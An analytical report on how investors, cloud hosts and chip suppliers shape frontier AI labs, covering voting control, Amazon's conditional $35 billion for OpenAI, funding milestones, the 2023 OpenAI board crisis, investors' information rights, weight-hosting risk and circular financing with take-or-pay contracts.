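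Elon Musk controls SpaceX, and with it xAI, through his votes. Before the two companies merged, he held about 42% of SpaceX's equity and about 79% of its votes. The merger will have changed these figures somewhat. xAI dropped its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024, and SpaceX has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust. Nvidia, MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority could not outvote Musk, whether they wanted xAI to move faster or to be more careful.

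Google DeepMind is the only one of these labs whose owner, Alphabet, can order it to release or withhold a model.

At the three labs that raised outside money, no strategic investor can use votes to set a release date. Power rests instead with the founders and a trust at Anthropic, a foundation at OpenAI, and one person at SpaceX.

### Amazon's $35 billion for OpenAI

Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion and had to pay $15 billion of it by the end of March 2026. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a securities filing with the contract attached, shows when the other $35 billion would be due.

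Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, at the same price as the first batch. It would have to buy them if OpenAI listed on a US stock market or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred. Amazon removed the definition of that event from the public version. OpenAI would have to notify Amazon within two business days of a Mandatory Funding Event, and Amazon would then have five business days to pay.

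Amazon could refuse to pay if OpenAI had agreed to sell itself, was insolvent or lacked the necessary regulatory approvals. The contract also contained a condition about "Specified Events" and a set of conditions headed "Commercial Agreements", all of which Amazon redacted. The commitment would end on 31 December 2028, or earlier if the two companies' collaboration agreement ended.

The collaboration agreement covered the sale of services built on OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud. In a separate contract, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion cloud deal and promised to use two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium AI chips. GeekWire points out that the collaboration agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what would end it. OpenAI had an extra reason to stay on good terms with Amazon's cloud business, because a serious dispute could also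 cost it $35 billion of investment.

The milestone is secret, but The Information reported in February that the conditions could include OpenAI achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across a wide range of tasks. Asked about the deal on CNBC, Sam Altman said, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that AGI was not involved, but Altman was describing deals that end when AGI is reached, so his remark doesn't rule out a payment triggered by AGI.

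Amazon still listed both triggers for its remaining payments to OpenAI in its report for the first quarter of 2026, quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). Although OpenAI had not gone public, Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Amazon gave no reason for paying.

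The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had not reached the technological milestone either. According to its account, relayed by 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its cloud contract with Microsoft in April. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action because the Amazon deal might breach that contract. OpenAI gave up its share of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI's models so that it could sell through other clouds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026).

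This account seems right, because the share price alone would not have made Amazon hurry. Amazon could have waited and bought at the February price at any time up to the end of 2028, as long as the commitment lasted. It had more reason to pay early if it wanted OpenAI on its cloud and chips, and the Microsoft contract was no longer an obstacle. One of the redacted conditions may have concerned a dispute with Microsoft, though nothing public confirms this.

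Microsoft owned about a quarter of OpenAI but could not use that stake to stop OpenAI from taking money from a rival cloud company. Its contract, though, gave it enough leverage to get a new deal. That fits the dependence view better than the influence view.

### Google, SoftBank and other conditions

Google's funding for Anthropic includes $30 billion tied to milestones that reportedly concern Anthropic's revenue. A revenue target is easy for both sides to measure, and Google also benefits if Anthropic meets it, since a bigger Anthropic is worth more and probably rents more of Google's computers.

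SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI in March 2025, but the total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not change its legal form by the end of that year. OpenAI completed this restructuring on 28 October, and SoftBank paid the rest by the end of December. Investors in OpenAI's October 2024 round had reportedly negotiated a similar condition that let them ask for their money back if the company did not convert within two years.

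The conditions investors placed on funding OpenAI are the clearest known case of investors influencing how a frontier lab is governed. OpenAI had to remove the cap on investors' earnings by a deadline, though it also wanted the change because the old structure made it harder to raise money. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI abandoned its December 2024 plan to end the nonprofit's control, which would have favoured investors most. SoftBank still paid. Its condition seems to have determined the timing of the restructuring, while state officials had a large say in its terms.

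Some conditions apply to the investor instead of the lab. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon agreed to give Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity and expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing. Anthropic does not have to release anything to qualify. The credit may still lead it to take on more computing capacity than it otherwise would. Chip makers use similar terms when they fund their customers.

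### What a milestone does to the cost of delay

A lab that delays a model already loses sales. A funding milestone adds to this if the delay makes the lab more likely to miss the milestone, and if replacing the money would be expensive. A rough formula for the added cost is:

*added cost = q × M × (1 − P₁/P₀)*

Here *q* is the increase in the chance of missing the milestone, *M* is the money at stake, *P₀* is the share price the investor agreed to pay and *P₁* is the price the lab could get from someone else.

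If OpenAI had missed the milestone for Amazon's $35 billion and its share price had fallen 30% below the agreed price, raising the same money elsewhere would have meant giving up about $10.5 billion more in stock. A delay that raised the chance of missing the milestone by 20 percentage points would therefore have had an expected cost of about $2.1 billion, which is significant but not huge for a company of OpenAI's size.

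A lab can lose by selling shares to an investor if the share price later rises. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion by November 2026, up from $852 billion in March. At the higher valuation, the shares Amazon bought for $35 billion were worth about $51 billion, ignoring the effect of new shares issued since, so OpenAI would have done better by selling them to somebody else later.

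A milestone therefore puts the most pressure on a lab when its prospects have worsened, which is also when it may be most tempted to release something early. If no other investor would step in at any price, the formula understates the problem, because the lab might be unable to pay for computing it has already ordered. Anthropic is in a much better position because it has large cash reserves, so losing Google's $30 billion would be a setback but wouldn't threaten the company.

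The type of milestone also matters:

- **Revenue.** A lab well above or well below its target can delay a model without changing the outcome. A lab just short of the target, with the deadline approaching, has a strong reason to release. For scale, if Anthropic's quarterly revenue stayed at $16.8 billion for one more quarter instead of growing by another 45%, it would end up about 31% below trend. This is an extreme case, since sales of existing models would probably keep growing.
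- **Flotation.** A lab preparing to list wants to show recent growth, which favours releasing. It also wants to avoid a safety disaster just before the sale, which favours care. Listing makes the company disclose more about its risks, too.
- **Capability.** A lab might be able to reach a capability milestone inside the company without releasing anything. This would speed up training more than deployment, and outsiders might not notice. It also matters who judges whether the lab has succeeded. Since October 2025, an independent panel has had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, because the declaration affects Microsoft's rights.

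Based on the Anthropic figures, a quarter without growth would cost the company about $7.6 billion in sales compared with the trend, and some of the lost customers might never come back. Lost sales are not the same as lost profit, but unless a lab is short of cash, losing customers to rivals probably gives it more reason to hurry than any funding milestone does.

### November 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it had all the formal power. Microsoft and the other investors could not vote anyone out. Some investors reportedly looked into suing the board, but they had a weak case because OpenAI's founding agreements put its mission ahead of investors' returns.

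Altman returned anyway, so votes did not decide the outcome. That leaves the question of who did.

Pressure from employees is one explanation for why OpenAI's board backed down after dismissing Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. OpenAI's value lay in its staff, so the board would have achieved very little by keeping control of the company without them. Microsoft could have hired Altman without the other employees, but this alone would not have forced the board to back down.

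The employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. An investor's offer to buy shares can influence staff even when the investor has no influence over directors. It is hard to say how much the sale mattered compared with loyalty to Altman and anger at how little the board had explained.

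Microsoft's job offers also mattered because they gave the staff somewhere to go. Other companies offered to hire them too, but Microsoft's licence and computers would have let them continue nearly the same work, making their threat to leave far more believable. Microsoft had also reportedly paid only part of its latest $10 billion commitment, much of it in cloud credits.

The board could probably have survived either a staff revolt or Microsoft's offer alone, but not both. Without the offer, staff would have had no obvious place to go and would have been more likely to split up or stay. This fits the UK competition authority's finding that Microsoft influenced events but did not drive them. Little of that influence came from Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's profits.

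The board's formal power did win some concessions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, lost their board seats, and Altman did not regain his until March 2024. Adam D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, stayed on the board. OpenAI also agreed to an outside investigation. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

The crisis is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated Altman's dismissal, concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has disputed part of this, saying that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Either way, Microsoft was protecting its access to the people who built the company's models, not trying to force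 the release of a particular one.

Anthropic's board would face a similar problem if it tried to dismiss Dario Amodei. The trust's directors have the power to do so, but the founders and staff could leave, and they also have a formal way to overrule the trust. Anthropic's rules partly formalize the power that OpenAI's staff used when they threatened to quit.

### The missing contract terms

Outsiders would learn more from unredacted contracts than from another study of share classes. Amazon omitted the OpenAI terms from its filing as "not material", a judgement about what matters to Amazon's shareholders. Amazon has now paid in full, so the omitted definitions can no longer affect OpenAI's decisions, but they would still show what a large strategic investor asks for.

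If the Mandatory Funding Event was reaching a revenue target, the deal gave OpenAI much the same incentives as ordinary competition. If it was reaching a certain AI capability, Amazon was offering money for faster progress towards the models that most worry safety researchers. The redacted commercial conditions could matter even more. A requirement for OpenAI to supply new models to Amazon's cloud by certain dates would be the most direct evidence yet for the influence view, while a requirement to buy a certain amount of computing power would fit the dependence view.

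Google's milestones for Anthropic are more useful for testing current behaviour, because researchers could compare the targets and deadlines with Anthropic's model release dates. They should also check whether any clause extends a deadline when a lab holds back a model for safety reasons. Such a clause would cost an investor little, so its absence would suggest that neither side had thought much about delay, or that the investor did not want to pay for it.

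## What investors can see inside a lab

An investor with no control over a lab may still learn a lot about it. That knowledge could help a rival catch up, make it easier to steal the lab's models, or alert someone to a danger the lab has kept quiet. Investors get information through their investment contracts, by reselling the lab's models, and by running the computers those models need. Only the contracts depend on owning shares.

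### Accounts, budgets and observer seats

Private companies don't have to publish accounts, so their investors bargain for information rights, which are contractual rights to see accounts and other non-public information. Information rights are among the most common subjects of investors' rights agreements, according to the template from the American venture capital association (NVCA, 2025).

In a typical deal, investors above a certain size get annual and quarterly accounts, next year's budget, and often monthly figures. They can also visit the company, inspect its books and question its managers. Some investors can send an observer, who attends board meetings and reads the board's papers but cannot vote. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI until July 2024.

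The company can usually withhold trade secrets, and investors must keep what they learn confidential. Many agreements also let the board refuse information to an investor that competes with the company. Under such a clause, Anthropic could share its budget with a mutual fund but not with Google. Foreign investors often give up access to technical information because that access can bring even a small stake under US national security review.

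Anthropic published its investors' rights agreement with its October filing, as one of 33 documents (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If the agreement follows the usual pattern, investors' rights to see accounts and budgets ended when Anthropic went public. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including chip prices and the revenue targets tied to Google's funding.

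A lab's accounts and budgets show investors how much it spends on compute and staff, and perhaps on safety research. They don't normally show whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. Investors with a right to be consulted may learn more, because the lab has to explain a decision to them before making it. Amazon's right to be consulted on Anthropic's significant business issues, for instance, could plausibly have covered a major release.

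### What a cloud company learns by reselling a model

Many of Claude's business customers buy it through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts. The cloud company handles the sale, so it can see who is buying, what they pay and how fast their use is growing. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that this gives the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate".

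About $14.6 billion, or 44%, of Anthropic's revenue came through these marketplaces in the first nine months of 2026. The share may already be falling. It was 48% in the first half, when revenue was $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, so a nine-month average of 44% implies a third-quarter share of about 40%. Each cloud company sees only the sales in its own marketplace.

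Sales data probably matters more for competition than for safety. Amazon could learn which customers are moving to Claude and target them with its own Nova models, which might slightly shorten Anthropic's lead. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its cloud partners might use what they learn about its operations in their competing products. But Amazon would learn the same things if it resold Claude without owning shares. Microsoft also resells Claude and apparently has a far smaller stake.

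### Weights, chips and licences

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the lab's permission and can usually train away its safety restrictions.

A cloud company normally needs a model's weights on its machines to sell the model through its own cloud service. Amazon sells Claude through its Bedrock service. Amazon's documentation describes copying each model into accounts that Amazon runs and the model's maker cannot enter. Encryption and access controls make it hard for a single Amazon employee to copy the weights, but Amazon operates many of those controls.

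A company can host a lab's models without owning any of the lab. The clearest case is SpaceX, which owns xAI and is not among the shareholders Anthropic has named. Cape Fear Advisors found in SpaceX's prospectus that it rents computing capacity in two data-centre clusters to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, under a contract that runs to May 2029. It isn't public which models Anthropic runs there or how it protects them.

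Much of Anthropic's compute comes from companies that are not its largest shareholders. Amazon, Google and Microsoft held $269 billion of its compute contracts in October (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*), about a third of the roughly $800 billion that Mowshowitz counted in the same filing.

Joint chip design exposes less than hosting does, but it can reveal a lab's plans earlier. To suit its Trainium chips to Claude, Amazon presumably needs to know roughly how big Anthropic's models are, how they split work between chips and what the next ones will need. When FTC staff reported on these partnerships in January 2025, customers could use chips designed by Amazon, Google and Microsoft only through those companies' clouds, so a lab that wanted the chips had to let their designer run the machines. Google's chips are now more widely available.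 Cape Fear Advisors describes a financing vehicle that bought some and leases them to Anthropic.

A licence can give an investor the right to use a lab's technology, whereas hosting gives only custody of it. Under terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products, including weights, until 2032. It also has rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an independent panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first. The companies define research to include models that OpenAI intends only for internal use, so Microsoft may have a claim on models that the public never sees.

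An investor's right to a lab's technology does not guarantee prompt delivery. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that OpenAI staff had complained that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, had shouted at one of their colleagues because he thought OpenAI was handing over new technology too slowly.

### What the FTC found

The FTC study is still the fullest official account of what the cloud companies can see. By the time of the report, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The FTC asked the five companies about their agreements and their practical effects, including decisions on new products, oversight rights and the topics of regular meetings.

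The staff found that the cloud companies had rights to consultation, control and exclusivity, to varying degrees. Some deals also gave the cloud company preferential treatment and possible influence through board seats. The partnerships left open the possibility of a cloud company buying the lab outright.

The findings on information were broader. Not every item below applied to every partnership. The right-hand column is an inference about safety, which the FTC staff did not study.

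| What the cloud company could get | Why it might matter for safety |
|---|---|
| Intellectual property related to the lab's most advanced models | More people and systems can reach what a thief would want |
| Development methods | A competitor can catch up, leaving the lab less time for testing |
| Confidential details from joint chip design | They hint at the size and design of future models |
| The lab's finances, model performance and infrastructure needs | They could show when a lab is short of money or preparing a large training run |
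| Customer usage and revenue | They could show misuse as well as demand |
| Possible exchanges of engineers | Know-how passes informally, and contracts can't easily control it |

FTC staff thought the cloud companies might use information from the labs to develop competing models, but didn't say that any had done so. Their summary of findings doesn't mention safety testing or delayed releases, even though the FTC had asked about decisions on new products. This omission is only weak evidence that investors didn't interfere with releases, because the staff combined or anonymised much of what they published to protect trade secrets.

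The information is also old. The companies supplied it up to September 2024, when Google's investment in Anthropic was less than a tenth of what it is now.

Two of the FTC's five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from part of the report, and Ferguson became chairman days later. The title of law firm Squire Patton Boggs' summary, *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, now looks premature, since the FTC does not seem to have brought a case over any of the three partnerships. By August 2025, another law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), called the report's significance uncertain because the Trump administration's emphasis on AI dominance appeared to be changing the agency's priorities.

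Earlier in 2026, the FTC began a safety inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and it has demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) describes an inquiry into risks to people. The inquiry could produce better evidence about safety than the 2024 study of cloud partnerships did, since METR's staff have worked inside Anthropic.

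### Does a stake put the weights at more risk?

Each additional company that hosts a lab's weights is another place to steal them from. If each of *n* hosts has a chance *p* of losing the weights in a given year, and the hosts fail independently, then:

*chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If *p* is 1%, an invented figure, the chance is about 3% with three hosts and nearly 7% with seven. The formula doesn't include whether a host owns shares, although that could affect *p*.

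An investor with a large stake in a lab has more reason to protect the lab's weights from outsiders. A theft that cut Anthropic's value by 5% would take about $8 billion off Amazon's stake, on top of any lost business. SpaceX has much less to lose, because either side can cancel its contract with Anthropic on ninety days' notice, which leaves only about $3.75 billion of rent certain at any time. SpaceX's own lab might also gain if Anthropic did badly. It isn't clear that these incentives affect the people who run data-centre security, who probably work to the same standards for every large customer.

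Owning shares is a weaker safeguard against the owner itself. Suppose Google could use something it learned about Claude to improve Gemini. If it cared only about money and expected no legal trouble, it would do so whenever:

*gain to Google > s × loss to Anthropic*

Google owns about 13.4% of Anthropic, so it would bear only about $134 million of a $1 billion loss to Anthropic. The stake gives Google a small reason not to misuse its access as Anthropic's cloud host, but contract law and the fear of losing other cloud customers probably deter it much more, and both apply equally to a host with no shares.

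Shares don't give an investor access to a lab's weights, but a large investment can help the investor negotiate that access, and this indirect effect may be more important. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all want to sell Claude, and an investment can help persuade a lab to put its models on one more cloud. Microsoft obtained its licence to OpenAI's technology through the same partnership as its investment. Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with data centres, has no publicly known comparable licence.

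### Could investors' information serve safety?

Some investors could notice dangers that a lab has not published. A cloud company might spot a very large training run from the lab's use of its computers. A board observer might see a document about cuts to a safety team. Amazon says model makers cannot see the prompts customers send through Bedrock, so Amazon may be better placed than Anthropic to notice some kinds of misuse there. It could then warn the lab, cut off the customer or stop selling the model.

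There doesn't seem to be a public case of an investor using inside information to make a lab delay or restrict a model for safety reasons. An investor that made such information public would probably break its confidentiality agreement and lower the value of its own shares. A private warning would be easier, but outsiders might never hear of it.

The best-documented case of an investor taking part in a lab's safety process is Microsoft's role at OpenAI. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early form of GPT-4, before the board had reviewed it. The New York Times reported the episode in 2024. Microsoft first disputed the account, then confirmed that the tests had gone ahead without prior review, though it said the board later approved them. Members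 of OpenAI's own board of directors reportedly heard about the breach from an employee. Microsoft skipped the review even though it had about as much information and formal involvement as any investor has had in a lab's safety process.

This one small test suggests that an investor that wants to use a model in its own products is a poor substitute for an independent evaluator, though it doesn't show that investors would ignore a serious danger. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. METR has no product to launch, and its job includes publishing its findings.

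### What a stock market listing changes

Listing on a stock exchange gives a lab's shareholders more equal access to information. A US rule called Regulation FD generally bars a listed company from giving important information to some shareholders before it tells the public. Anthropic now has to publish quarterly and annual reports, and shareholders can sue if its prospectus misled them. A venture fund that used to receive monthly figures will mostly read the same reports as everyone else.

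A listed company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. A theft of Claude's weights would almost certainly be material. The US attorney general can delay the disclosure on grounds of national security or public safety. Before the listing, Anthropic's investors might have heard about a theft privately, or not at all.

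Cloud companies keep most of their access to a lab's information after it lists its shares. Regulation FD makes an exception for anyone who agrees to keep the information confidential, as commercial partners normally do. Amazon can still see its own sales of Claude every day, and Google can still work with Anthropic on chips. Insider trading law bars them from trading Anthropic shares on important secrets, but not from using what they learn to plan their own products. Listing therefore probably widens the information gap between investors that are also suppliers and those that only own shares.

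The listing also made Anthropic describe its risks to everyone at once, and the company added more text on AI safety in its amended filing of early November, according to Rijo. The October version mentioned existential risk only briefly, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Disclosure law covers what matters to shareholders financially, so a company could comply fully while leaving out test results that would worry a safety researcher.

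OpenAI is still private, and what its investors can see depends on the rights they negotiated. SpaceX publishes accounts, but these may include little about how xAI handles safety, because xAI is only one part of a company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet.

Even after a lab lists its shares, outsiders can't easily work out who hosts its models. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings. Both sides named only four of the 18 relationships: those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. The prospectus didn't name Akamai, a cloud company to which Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion, so a shareholder would have had to read Akamai's filings to find out.

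## Chip and cloud companies that fund their own customers

Much of the money that chip makers and cloud companies put into frontier labs comes back to them as orders. The US Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 describes how this works. Chip designers help AI companies borrow by promising lenders that the chips securing a loan will keep a certain value. The chip designers and the big cloud companies usually buy shares in the borrowers too. The Fed calls this "circular financing", according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the report on the Chinese business news site Yicai. More generally, the term covers any arrangement in which a supplier funds, lends to or guarantees a customer that then buys the supplier's products.

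These deals often come with a take-or-pay commitment, which obliges the buyer to pay a minimum sum whether or not it uses the service. A lab with such a commitment owes the money even if it decides a new model is too dangerous to release. If supplier finance leads labs to sign bigger contracts, it could make them less willing to delay a release.

### How common it is

*Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, counts 972 cases between 2021 and 2025 in which one of 1,246 AI companies invested in another. It calls an investment circular if the two companies also traded with each other at any time in those years. Only 16% of the deals were circular, but they accounted for 46% of the money invested. In 64% of the circular relationships, the investor was the supplier.

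The 46% figure probably overstates how much suppliers themselves invested. Frost and colleagues count a whole funding round if one supplier joins it. A chip maker that put $100 million into a customer's $10 billion round would add $10 billion to the total. Their definition also doesn't require any link between the investment and the customer's purchases.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) looked more narrowly at 14 publicly disclosed deals, according to Mark (2026), *Fed governor flags $3.8 trillion in AI obligations while circular financing spreads*, a post on an investment blog. The companies being funded received $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, and committed to $1.4 trillion of purchases, mostly cloud services and chips. That is about $1.47 of spending for every dollar received, and they will have to get the other 47 cents from their own customers or new investors.

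Headlines about the Fed's report gave a much larger figure, more than $3 trillion, which covers the obligations of seven big technology companies, not of the labs. It combines more than $1 trillion of leases that have not started with more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). Little of this is support for customers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion, of which guarantees for other companies made up $115 billion, or about 4%. A guarantee that Nvidia signed in August raises the share to about 7%. The rest is the seven companies' own leases and orders.

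### Shares that come back as orders

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI deployed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) Money could also return to Nvidia through Oracle. *The AI Story Isn’t Going in Circles*, a defence of such deals by the investment firm Neuberger Berman, notes that Oracle, which had just announced a $300 billion contract with OpenAI, had agreed to spend tens of billions of dollars on Nvidia chips.

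The letter was not binding. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in December 2025 that the two companies had still not signed a final agreement, and in March 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a $100 billion investment would probably not happen. Nvidia instead bought $30 billion of shares in OpenAI's 2026 funding round. OpenAI said at the time that it would use five gigawatts of Nvidia capacity, three for running models and two for training them.

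The original letter would have put more pressure on OpenAI, because a slower build-out would have meant slower funding. The $30 billion doesn't seem to depend on how quickly OpenAI installs chips.

Anthropic made a similar deal in November 2025. Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia chips. Anthropic doesn't have to repay the investment, so the $30 billion bill is easier to pay. If Anthropic would have ordered the same amount of computing anyway, the investment gave it more freedom to delay a model. If it ordered the computing only because of the investment, it now has to raise or earn at least $15 billion more, which makes delay harder.

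### Guarantees of a lab's rent

When a developer borrows to build a data centre, the lender wants to be sure that the tenant will pay rent for long enough to repay the loan. If the tenant is OpenAI, which loses money, the lender may not want to rely on its promise alone. Nvidia can reassure the lender by promising to pay the rent if OpenAI doesn't.

On 17 August 2026, Nvidia signed a guarantee of up to $105 billion for a data-centre campus in Ohio that SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank, is building for OpenAI. Press reports in July had put a planned Nvidia guarantee for OpenAI's data centres at $250 billion. Under the signed guarantee, Nvidia would have to pay only if a tenant became insolvent or missed payments and did not make them up, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The guarantee takes effect in steps as the leases start, and shrinks over 20 years.

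Chip makers also guarantee the resale value of chips. If a borrower fails and the lender sells the borrower's chips for less than the guaranteed price, the chip maker covers the difference. A general slowdown in AI would lower resale prices just as more borrowers got into trouble, so a chip maker with many such guarantees has an extra reason to want demand to stay high across the industry. It could therefore oppose rules or agreements that slowed every lab at once, even if it had little objection to one lab delaying one model.

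Neither type of guarantee reduces what a lab owes. Nvidia's guarantee lets OpenAI commit to many years of rent on buildings that lenders might otherwise have refused to finance.

### Notes that stand in for rent

Broadcom designs chips with Google and leases some of them to Anthropic. Under an agreement dated 31 March 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in Anthropic's notes, or promises to pay later, instead of cash rent. According to Rijo, who read the contract in the exhibits to Anthropic's filing, Anthropic can use the notes only to cover the quarterly fees that one of its subsidiaries owes Broadcom, and cannot draw them in cash.

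The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter instead of collecting. A $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. Notes that Anthropic issues during a "Breach Period", presumably a time when it has broken the agreement, carry 13% interest, and the same $1 billion would grow to about $1.90 billion.

These terms make a short delay easier, at least at first. If Anthropic held back a model and its sales suffered, it could pay Broadcom with notes and keep its cash for staff and other suppliers. But with the full $42 billion outstanding, each extra quarter before repayment would add about $945 million in interest at the normal rate. That is much less than the sales Anthropic might lose in the same quarter.

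Borrowing at 9% seems expensive for a company with more than $100 billion in the bank. Anthropic signed the agreement before its two largest share sales, so it may have valued the credit more then than it would now.

### Shares for the customer

In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy AMD stock instead of investing in OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD chips and received a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the right to the first batch when AMD ships the first gigawatt. Later batches depend on further purchases and on AMD's share price reaching targets that rise to $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

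The warrant works like a discount that grows if AMD does well. It also gives OpenAI a reason to take delivery of chips on schedule, whether or not it releases anything that runs on them. AMD gave Meta a similar warrant in February 2026. Meta has a large advertising business and didn't need AMD's help to pay for chips, which suggests AMD offered the warrant mainly to compete with Nvidia for orders.

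The headline figure for a deal is often much larger than what the supplier signs or pays.

| Deal | Announced or reported | Signed | Paid or used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's shares in OpenAI | Up to $100 billion, September 2025 | $30 billion, early 2026 | Round closed in March 2026 |
| Nvidia's guarantee of OpenAI's rent | $250 billion, July 2026 | Up to $105 billion, August 2026 | Nvidia pays only if a tenant defaults |
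| AMD's warrant for OpenAI | Up to 160 million AMD shares, October 2025 | Same | OpenAI earns it in stages as it buys chips |
| Broadcom's notes for Anthropic | Up to $42 billion, disclosed October 2026 | Same, March 2026 | Anthropic issues them as rent falls due; never in cash |

### What a delay would cost Anthropic

Figures in Anthropic's prospectus allow a rough estimate of what the company would owe under take-or-pay contracts during a delay. Its commitments of $110 billion to Amazon and at least $121.3 billion to Google average about $11.0 billion and $16.6 billion a year over their terms, or roughly $28 billion a year combined. That is $6.9 billion a quarter, though actual payments will probably start lower and rise as new data centres open.

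The two bills would take about 41% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The $131 billion it had before its IPO would cover both for more than four and a half years, even with no revenue.

The $6.9 billion is not the cost of delaying a model for a quarter, because Anthropic owes it either way. The contracts matter because they limit how much Anthropic can save when it sells less. The cost of a delay is roughly:

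*cost of delay = S − a × C*

Here *S* is the lost sales, *C* is the cost of the computing that would have served those sales, and *a* is the fraction of that cost the lab can save or put to good use. The value of *a* is 1 for a lab that pays only for what it uses, and 0 for a lab with a take-or-pay contract and no other use for the computers.

In the earlier case, a delay keeps Anthropic's revenue flat for one quarter and costs it about $7.6 billion in sales. Suppose that serving customers takes 50 cents of computing for each dollar of revenue, an invented figure.

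| | Pays only for what it uses | Take-or-pay, half the spare capacity useful | Take-or-pay, all spare capacity idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | $7.6 billion | $7.6 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Computing cost saved or put to use | $3.8 billion | $1.9 billion | Nothing |
| Cost of the delay | $3.8 billion | $5.7 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Share of the $131 billion in hand | 2.9% | 4.4% | 5.8% |

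On these assumptions, take-or-pay contracts could double the cost of a delay. If computing took only 30 cents of each dollar, the cost would rise by about 43%, from $5.3 billion to $7.6 billion.

Take-or-pay contracts probably have almost no effect on Anthropic at the moment. The company spent about $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter because its long contracts didn't provide enough. If it had sold less, it could have rented less short-term computing and still used the capacity it was already paying for, or it could have used spare machines for research. Take-or-pay would matter much more if demand fell and Anthropic had to pay for computers that nobody wanted to use.

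Even the highest figure in the table looks small next to the value of the company. The value of Amazon's stake at the flotation implies that Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion. For shareholders alone, a delay costing $3.8 billion would be worthwhile if it made a disaster that destroyed the company about 0.35 percentage points less likely. A delay costing $7.6 billion would have to make it about 0.7 points less likely. The contracts could therefore rule out some delays that would otherwise be worthwhile, but not those that address a serious risk. This calculation ignores harm to people other than shareholders, and that harm is the main reason to worry about dangerous models.

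A longer pause would be harder but probably still possible. If Anthropic's revenue stayed flat for a year, it would not quite cover what the company owes all its suppliers for that year. Anthropic would have to use its savings to pay the rest, along with its staff and other costs, and it has enough to do so.

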